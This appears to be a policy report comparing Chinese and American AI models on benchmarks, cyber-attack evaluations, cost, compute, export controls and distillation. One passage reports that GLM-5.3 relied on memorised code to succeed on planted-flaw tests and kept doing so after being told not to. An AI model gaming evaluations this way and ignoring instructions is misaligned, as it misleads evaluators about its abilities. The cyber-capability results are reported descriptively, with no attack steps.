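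The same pattern appeared before V4 in a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 93% on SMT 2025, slightly above GPT-5's 92%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, it scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%.

### Why DeepSeek's report and CAISI's differed by six months

DeepSeek's estimate of a two-month lag and CAISI's estimate of eight months can both rest on accurate scores. CAISI's table has evidence for both in its scores for V4 and Opus 4.6, which was then about two months old. V4 led on four of the five mathematics and science tests and trailed by one point on the fifth. Opus 4.6 led by 5 to 17 points on the table's four remaining tests.

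DeepSeek's report left out the three tests on which V4 did worst in CAISI's evaluation. It could not have included PortBench, which CAISI has not published. Even a developer that tries to be fair will tend to improve its model on the well-known tests that customers look up, so its scores can all be accurate and still, taken together, overstate the model's ability. The same caution applies to the scores that American companies publish when they launch a model.

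CAISI's choice of tests can also be questioned. The agency built two of the three tests with the largest gaps, and V4's 32% on the cyber test is an estimate based on a subset of the tasks. The token limits may also have affected the results, because a model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer is more likely to run out. CAISI says its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', partly because of its token budget.

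The government showed that it had a stake in the answer when CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

CAISI answers that it committed to the set of benchmarks in advance. That rules out running many tests and publishing the ones that make V4 look worst, but CAISI could still have chosen kinds of task on which Chinese models were already known to be weak. It knew from the 2025 test of Kimi K2 Thinking that these included cyber security and agentic work, and it had since added harder tests of both.

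The objection has some force, but it doesn't fully account for the result. ARC-AGI-2 comes from a private foundation, and V4 trailed by 33 points on that test too. CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers, including V4's low cost. British testers have since helped measure Chinese models on long cyber tasks and found a similar weakness.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on cyber security

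In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from two tests. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that a model has to attack in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

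| Result | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 20 on average | 0 | Not given |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |
| Attempts that completed the network, out of 10 | 6 and 7 for the best two | 1 | Not given |

The 76% average for American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

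K3's zero is unlikely to be bad luck. If it could fully exploit more than about 7% of such flaws, it would fail on all 41 less than one time in twenty. This calculation treats the tasks as independent, which is a generous assumption because they all concern the same piece of software. The ten attempts on the network are too few for a precise success rate, but the average step reached also suggests limited ability.

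The two institutes called their results preliminary. The way K3 was hosted limited them to a few tests. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what the models can do, and ordinary customers would get less help from the American ones. The network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms. K3's one success therefore shows that it can attack a small, poorly protected network on its own once someone has given it initial access.

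Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did worse than K3 on both tests, but it was still only months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and similar in cyber security to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. UK AISI also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but on long ones it only matched the older Claude Opus 4.5. UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

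Press coverage at the time made GLM-5.2 sound stronger. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that its agentic abilities rivalled those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found it on a par with leading American models. Semgrep's result covered only one type of flaw in web applications. According to Cyber Security News, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scored 32% to 37% on a measure that combines how many real flaws a model finds with how many of its reports are correct. Semgrep and the government testers can both be right, because a model may be good at spotting one kind of flaw and still be poor at turning flaws into working attacks.

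### GLM-5.3 and the House committees' statement

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It had trained the model to find and exploit security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued that the American lead had shrunk. They cited an unnamed American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which its American developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds in critical areas of national security".

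The description fits an analysis that Anthropic published on 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building exploits on its own. According to Anthropic's figures, as given in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%.

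The five months run from the launch of Mythos Preview in April to Anthropic's article in September, but the models came out a little over four months apart. That gap agrees with an estimate by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, reported by AsiaOne, of a lag of about four months behind the leading American systems in cyber security.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the finding also vindicates its decision to restrict Mythos Preview on the grounds that other developers would soon catch up. But other testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai itself scored GLM-5.3 at 54% on ExploitBench, while the British and American institutes had scored GLM-5.2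 at 24%.

The primary source changes the conclusion for this one kind of task. In July, the best Chinese model tested had not produced any full exploits on ExploitBench. By the end of September, there was good evidence of a Chinese model near the level of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber benchmarks. If American models had stayed on the earlier trend, they would have reached its level around November 2026, about three months after GLM-5.3.

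The finding still supports the claim that Chinese models follow American ones closely, not that they have caught up, because American models had improved since April. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's comparison with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding flaws, scoring 84.5% to Mythos 5's 83.8% on a test called CyberGym. But at building exploits, it scored 54% to Mythos 5's 78%.

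The security firm Irregular then tried GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. AsiaOne notes that the tests were not identical, so the success rates can't be compared exactly, but a difference that large is unlikely to come only from the choice of scenarios.

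Irregular also found a problem with testing models on public code. It had inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered one, which is easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. In further tests, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so.

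Irregular has also seen closed models use memorised code, so its finding is a reason to distrust high scores on tests built from open-source code, including CyberGym if models use memorised code there too. The finding does not show that Chinese scores are more inflated than American ones.

### Why long tasks widen the gap

A small difference in reliability becomes a large one when a task has many steps. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 93%. On single questions they look similar. If a task needs 32 steps and any mistake ends the attempt, the first model finishes 0.99^32, or about 72%, of its attempts, and the second finishes 0.93^32, or about 10%.

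Real tasks are more forgiving, because models can notice mistakes and try again, and some steps are much harder than others. Still, the arithmetic helps explain how a model can almost match the frontier on exam questions but complete a simulated network only once in ten attempts. It also fits UK AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 lagged about three months further behind on long cyber tasks than on narrow ones. GLM-5.3's success with multi-stage attacks followed a progression that Irregular had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3 was released. That gap is twice the lag NIST estimated for cyber security as a whole.

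Software engineering may be an exception. FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects, ranked the Chinese model GLM-5.3 second to Claude Fable 5, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. GLM-5.3's average rank across the projects was 4.5, compared with 2.9 for Fable 5. For this test, GLM-5.3 ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for managing a model's coding work.

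This is the strongest independent result for a Chinese model on long tasks. It is hard to reconcile with V4's 44% on PortBench unless Chinese developers improved quickly between April and August or Z.ai is better at coding than DeepSeek. Both are plausible. Z.ai has concentrated on coding, and it reported a 50% improvement over GLM-5.2 on its internal coding test. But a ranking depends on which models took part, and GLM-5.3 still fails many harder tasks. It scored 88% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 28% on the harder version 3.0.

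### The closed Chinese models

Government testers have focused on Chinese models with open weights. The recent evaluations NIST lists cover GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. There seems to be no comparable public test of Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, ByteDance's flagship Doubao Seed models or Baidu's Ernie 5.0.

Part of the reason is that testing Qwen4-Max would require CAISI to send its held-out questions to Alibaba's servers. CAISI could run V4 on chips it controlled because DeepSeek had published the weights. The problem was milder for Kimi K3, which the British and American institutes tested a few days before the planned release of its weights. They could run only a small selection of tests.

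If one of the closed models is better than the best open ones, the published results make Chinese developers look weaker than they are. The Artificial Analysis index, which also covers closed models, provides some evidence against a large difference. MiniMax M4, which was closed at launch, only equalled the open Kimi K3.1 Pro on it. But the index has far fewer long cyber tasks than the government tests, so it can't settle how well the closed models would do on such tasks.

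### What a completed task costs

Chinese companies are known for low prices. Developers usually quote a price per million tokens, but customers care about the cost of a finished job. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many more of them or has to start again after failing.

CAISI compared the cost of using V4 with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was about as capable and no more expensive per token. It counted only tasks that both models solved. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. The comparison excluded PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

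The range is wide partly because the two companies charge differently for different kinds of token:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the service has already processed (cached) | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

At these prices, summarizing a 100,000-token document in 2,000 tokens costs about 18 cents with V4 and about 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Suppose instead that an agent reads 100,000 new tokens, rereads its earlier work, using 3 million cached tokens in total, and writes 50,000 tokens. That job costs about 39 cents with V4 and about 53 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. So V4 is more than twice as expensive for the first job and about a quarter cheaper for the second, even if both models use the same number of tokens.

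The choice of American model matters just as much. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though they scored the same on the Artificial Analysis index of the time. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, used this comparison to show how cheap Chinese models are. But GPT-5.2 was an American flagship, and buyers who don't need the best model can choose a smaller one from the same company. When CAISI used GPT-5.4 mini for its comparison, it found a much smaller Chinese cost advantage.

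The Axios report on GLM-5.2 has a related weakness. It said the model cost about half as much to run as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but CAISI found it similar to the older GPT-5.2, so some of the discount was the lower price of a less capable model.

Chinese models have not always had the price advantage. In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. DeepSeek had reversed this seven months later, and an American company could do the same with a cheaper small model.

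For late 2026, list prices are available, but no public test compares American and Chinese models by cost per task the way CAISI did. EvoLink, a company that sells access to models, lists GLM-5.3 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. The input price is almost twice that of GPT-5.4 mini in the spring, and the output price is nearly the same. GLM-5.3 is stronger than V4 was in April, so it may be worth the price, but these figures don't support the general claim that Chinese models cost a fraction of what American ones do. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is a better example of a very cheap Chinese model, at $0.003 per million cached input tokens during off-peak times.

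A low price also doesn't necessarily mean that a developer is efficient. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers make heavy losses and rely on state investment and subsidised compute. Open weights make it possible to partly check whether a model is cheap to run, because companies outside China can sell access to the same models. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, counted at least 16 providers based outside China that offered DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon. These providers have to pay for their own chips and electricity. If they can sell access cheaply without making a loss, the model is cheap to run, though their prices don't show what DeepSeek spent on training.

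### What adoption by American companies says about capability

The House committees spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese models. They requested documents and briefings from the travel company Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and competitive with leading American systems.

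The first two reasons can be enough on their own. A company that wants to sort customer messages or summarise records needs a model that does this reliably at low cost. It gains little from paying for one that can also solve research problems or work alone for a day. The company can also train an open-weight model on its own data and run it on its own servers. Adoption therefore shows that Chinese models are good enough for the jobs companies give them, which is useful evidence against the view that they only do well on benchmarks. It is weak evidence for parity with American models, because most of those jobs don't require a frontier model.

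Anysphere is the most informative of the three cases. Its customers are programmers, who would soon notice bad code, and coding is a task on which the best models still differ. But a company can improve an open model considerably with further training, in which case the quality of a product built on a Chinese model is partly due to the American company's work.

Download counts are an even less reliable measure of capability. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, more than any other model family, according to Luong. But developers may build on a model because it comes in convenient sizes or they already know how to use it. Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI considered the most capable Chinese model at its release, had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss had in its own. Yet Kimi scored higher than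 gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks in CAISI's comparison.

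## How much computing power each side can use

Chinese developers need enough chips to stay within a year of the American frontier. They use chips to train models, test training methods, and serve customers. A chip doing one of these jobs can't do the others at the same time.

A training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Before it starts, researchers try many ideas on smaller models and discard most of them. The computing power needed to serve a model grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks, so agents that work for hours have greatly increased it.

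In November 2026, DeepSeek reportedly capped free users' daily use, limited the length of their messages and cut off long conversations. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, describes these limits as a way to preserve scarce compute. Releasing open weights takes some of the demand off Chinese developers' chips, because other companies can run the models on their own. Bresnick found many American cloud companies hosting Chinese models.

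### How outsiders count the chips

Developers rarely publish how many chips they have, so researchers start by estimating how many were sold. They divide Nvidia's quarterly revenue by chip prices to get a rough total, then use company accounts, announced contracts and the power capacity of data centres to estimate who has the chips. Estimates of smuggled and rented chips are less reliable because they depend on court cases, leaks and reports of individual deals.

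Chips also differ in speed, so researchers convert them to a common unit. Some estimates use the B300-equivalent, which is the processing speed of one Nvidia B300, and others use the older H100. One B300 is as fast as 2 to 3.5 H100s, depending on the number format the chips use.

In a December 2026 study, Pilz and Khan estimated that the top five American developers averaged 1.37 million B300-equivalents and the top five Chinese developers averaged 130,000. The ratio is about 10 to 1, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18.

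Computing power varied widely among the companies in these averages. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 1.8 million each. ByteDance's Seed team had 350,000 of the five Chinese companies' total of 650,000, and the other four averaged 75,000. DeepSeek had 35,000, about a fiftieth of what OpenAI had.

Pilz and Khan get different ratios when they count differently:

| What they count | US advantage |
|---|---|
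| Processing speed, top five developers on each side | 10 to 1 |
| Processing speed, all chips by where they are | 11 to 1 |
| Processing speed, all chips by the nationality of the user | 8 to 1 |
| Memory bandwidth, top developers | 6 to 1 |

The two national ratios differ because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia are included in Malaysia's total when counting by location, but in China's when counting by user. Pilz and Khan put foreign rental at about a third of Chinese compute. Removing that third would raise the ratio from 8 to 12. American companies use chips abroad too, which probably explains why the ratio by location is 11 rather than 12.

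Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory, often limits how fast the chip can serve users, because it has to read the model's active parameters again for each new token. Chinese companies own many chips that are weak at arithmetic but have fairly good bandwidth. For example, Nvidia's H20, which was designed to comply with earlier American limits on sales to China, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed and slightly more bandwidth. The 6 to 1 ratio is therefore a better guide to serving than the 10 to 1 ratio, which is the better guide to training.

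Pilz and Khan favour tighter export controls, but it is not obvious which way that would bias them, because a large American lead suggests that the controls work, while a large amount of rented Chinese compute suggests that they leak. Other estimates are similar or slightly lower. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses 9 to 1, and Dan Wang uses roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Such estimates often rely on the same chip sales data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

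### Nvidia chips, bought and smuggled

Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, according to Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Some of these chips reached China before US export controls covered them, and others were versions that Nvidia slowed down to comply.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, reopened part of the market. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation older than the B300.

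The think tank IFP (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the total computing power of China's domestic chip output for the year. In a separate analysis, IFP calculated that Chinese developers could use such chips to match American training clusters at about 50% higher cost.

Around June, a reader commented on an Asia Society page that no H200 chips had been delivered because Beijing had told the approved buyers to hold off. This is weak evidence, but licence counts can overstate the number of chips in use.

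Smuggling adds an unknown number of chips. Pensalwar (2026) says in a *Fortune* commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. At about $40,000 each, that sum would buy 250,000 B300s, almost twice the average holding of a top Chinese developer. The true number would be lower if the money also paid for servers and networking, and the computing power would be lower if many of the chips were older. Even half that amount would matter to companies of DeepSeek's size.

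### Huawei's output

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. The gap in computing power is wider because Huawei's chips are much slower. Its output would equal 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei.

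This 25 to 1 ratio compares two manufacturers, not two countries. Nvidia sells worldwide, including to companies that rent chips to Chinese customers.

Epoch worked out the total from Huawei's supply of memory. The fastest AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Chinese factories make little of it, so the number of stacks Huawei can get limits how many processors it can finish.

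| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the units therefore depend on foreign memory. A teardown of Huawei's 910C also found processors made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. A model trained on Huawei chips would be good evidence for the independence claim only if all the parts of those chips were Chinese.

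With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Based on the 2026 figures, that would be roughly 230,000 H100-equivalents, close to IFP's estimate of domestic output. The difference between Epoch's 880,000 and IFP's implied 250,000 may therefore come mostly from foreign parts and slower memory.

Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that China is "right behind us". Huawei can partly compensate by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, but a company still has to obtain and power all those chips.

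### Renting abroad and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies already needed a licence to own advanced American chips abroad, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated in guidance of 31 May, but they could rent the same chips from foreign data centres. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia. These arrangements were legal at the time, and many of the contracts run for five to seven years.

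Nobody knows how much US compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. It also cites an estimate of about 1 million by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who thought this would add at least 80% to China's compute. Rented compute would then make up at least 44% of all the compute China can use, compared with Pilz and Khan's figure of one third.

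BIS filed a rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

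The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so roughly 220 of them reach the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s have a combined TPP about 45 times the threshold. Operators cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several small sites, because BIS adds up the compute of linked data centres.

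Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". BIS also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for American companies there. An operator that hosts an open Chinese model for its own customers does not seem to need a licence, because the compute does not go to a Chinese company.

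The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A week later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List, its list of organisations to which exports need a licence. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that Megaspeed had been under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

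It is too early to see the rule's effect on Chinese models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes companies losing access to both American chips and the outputs of American models. In *AI*, the blogger Parekh (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Huawei has become central to China's AI effort. Alibaba's decision to train its next model on its own chips and MiniMax's support for domestic ones are consistent with that shift, but both companies must have started the work before November. DeepSeek's limits on free users may also have been unrelated to the rule.

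### Turning a compute deficit into a delay

The amount of compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year as developers find better methods. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, a model that needs 100 units of compute today will need 100/g in a year. A developer with a k-fold deficit can afford the model once the requirement has fallen k-fold, which takes

delay = ln k / ln g years.

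*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which makes g about 2.8. With Pilz and Khan's k of 10, the delay is ln k / ln g = 2.30 / 1.04, or 2.2 years.

The observed lag is much shorter. Epoch's average was seven months, and CAISI estimated eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At this rate of improvement, an eight-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of only 2 to 1, which leaves a factor of five to explain. Uncertainty about the compute ratio or the halving time is not enough to account for the difference. A ratio of 6 to 1 would still produce a lag of 21 months. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the halving time runs from five to 14 months, and even a five-month halving time would produce a lag of 17 months.

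Much of the difference arises because the formula treats the smaller developer's compute as fixed, when in reality it grows. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), also at Epoch, found that the compute used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year. If developers in both countries increase their compute fourfold a year, the ratio between them stays the same, but the smaller developer gains from more chips as well as better methods. The delay then becomes ln k / ln(4g), or about 11 months for a tenfold deficit. An eight-month lag would correspond to a deficit of 5 to 1, which differs from the tenfold deficit by only a factor of two.

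The difference between the predicted and measured lag is larger for DeepSeek. OpenAI has about 51 times as much computing power, which implies a lag of almost four years by the first formula and 19 or 20 months by the second, while CAISI measured a lag of eight months.

One possible reason is that a smaller company puts a larger share of its compute into a single model, while OpenAI also serves hundreds of millions of people and develops many products. Followers also need fewer experiments, because published research and released products show them what works. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) suggests that Chinese developers may have better methods than the formula allows for. They may also have saved compute through distillation. The measured lag may also understate the real one, because it leaves out unreleased American models.

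Better methods may also help some companies more than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many of the gains were much greater for large training runs than for small ones. A company with a tenth of the compute would then benefit less from the same discoveries, so they would explain less of how it keeps up.

The formulas are more useful for estimating how the lag would change. If Chinese developers lost all their rented chips and replaced none, they would have two-thirds of their present compute. That would add nearly five months to the lag by the first formula and two by the second. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the total lag could reach nine months after the new restrictions. That is consistent with either result and would still support the close-follower claim.

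### Enough for one model, or too little to keep up

A developer with enough chips to train one very good model may not need as many as its rival. Training a model like MiniMax M4, with 66 billion active parameters, on 40 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. A B300 can do about 4.5 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, and large runs might achieve 30% of that. At that rate, DeepSeek's 35,000 B300-equivalents would finish the run in about four days.

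This estimate is optimistic, because DeepSeek's chips are probably a mix of types that do not all work together, and the company also needs them for experiments, later stages of training and customers. But it shows why a 50 to 1 advantage in chips does not necessarily produce a much better model. The advantage matters more as runs get larger. A run 50 times the size would occupy all of DeepSeek's chips for more than six months, but would occupy OpenAI's for about four days, so OpenAI could find a mistake and start again within a week.

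Parrack argues that the compute deficit matters because AI systems increasingly do AI research themselves, so more compute allows more artificial researchers as well as more experiments. The work does not divide perfectly, so Parrack estimates that a leading American developer with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast. That is close to the square root of the compute advantage, and by the same rule a tenfold advantage would make research about three times as fast.

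Even at the smaller figure, 1.9 times as fast, American research would pull ahead by almost 11 months of Chinese developers' work every year if they learned nothing from it. Better American models would then speed up American research further, so the gap would grow faster. In practice Chinese developers learn a great deal from American work, which slows or prevents this compounding as long as they can keep doing it.

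So far the lag does not show this pattern. Estimates stayed around seven or eight months from 2023 to spring 2026, even though the American companies had far more chips. The wider gap in scores after November's American releases could be the first sign of compounding or only the usual jump after a new flagship model. The earlier record is a limited test of the argument because AI has only recently begun to do a large share of the research.

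Rhodium Group describes a similar disagreement in Washington. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think the United States has limited time to use its compute lead. Huang and his allies expect AI's contribution to research to be another gradual step, and argue that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance.

Rhodium also estimated that if Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power through American cloud providers, the American advantage would fall from a peak of 7 to 1 in 2027 to between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 in 2030. With strict enforcement and no H200 sales, it would reach 12 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it could range from 5 to 1 if Chinese chip production grows quickly to 17 to 1 if it does not. By the second formula, a ratio of 3 to 1 means a delay of about five months and 17 to 1 means 14 months, before any compounding. The close-follower claim could therefore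 stop being true by 2030 if the United States enforces its controls and Chinese factories do not expand fast enough.

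## How much Chinese progress depends on American models

Chinese developers trail the American frontier by less time than their shortage of computing power would predict. US officials attribute this smaller-than-expected gap mostly to distillation, which means training on the outputs of other models, in this case American ones. Chinese officials and some analysts credit Chinese engineering. Both explanations could be partly right, so the independence claim depends on how much further behind Chinese models would be without American outputs.

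### How one model learns from another

The developer of a new model (the student) writes prompts covering the skills it wants the student to learn and sends them to a stronger model (the teacher). It collects the teacher's answers, preferably with the steps used to reach them, and removes duplicates and mistakes. It can catch many mistakes automatically, for example by running code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known result. Then it trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers.

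If the teacher answered prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the student gives to the token that the teacher wrote next, and the sum runs over every token in the answer. L would be zero if the student predicted every token with certainty. Developers use the same formula to train on text written by people.

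The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems itself and receives a reward when it succeeds. It may write thousands of tokens and receive only a single grade, right or wrong. If it never succeeds, it has nothing to learn from. Distillation takes much less compute because a copied solution gives the student a target at every token.

In a small example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

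Developers also use American models without copying their answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how an American model can filter errors out of training data or grade the attempts of the model being trained during reinforcement learning. Grading is valuable when success is hard to check. A simple program can verify a sum, but only a capable model can judge whether a large piece of software still works properly after being rewritten in another programming language.

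### What transfers and what does not

In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own R1 model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on the science test GPQA.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
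| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's ability on MATH but very little of it on GPQA, where guessing among four options would score 25%. A small model can hold methods for solving familiar kinds of problems but not broad scientific knowledge. OpenAI's "mini" models are also weak at recalling facts.

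DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without using R1's answers. That model scored 47% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the version distilled from R1. A developer with a small model and access to a good teacher model would therefore waste compute by training without the teacher's answers.

Skill at long tasks is harder to copy because a transcript of a teacher model repairing a program shows how it recovered from its own mistakes, and the student model will make different ones. The student has to practise by trial and error in working software environments. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom Epoch AI cites, argues that reasoning across many such environments usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. Building the environments and running the practice takes engineers and chips, even if an American model grades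 the results.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad, near-frontier ability severalfold, but less than tenfold. The evidence is thin. The American model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. Savings on a single benchmark can be much larger, but they are a poor guide to a model's general ability.

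### What Anthropic and the US government documented

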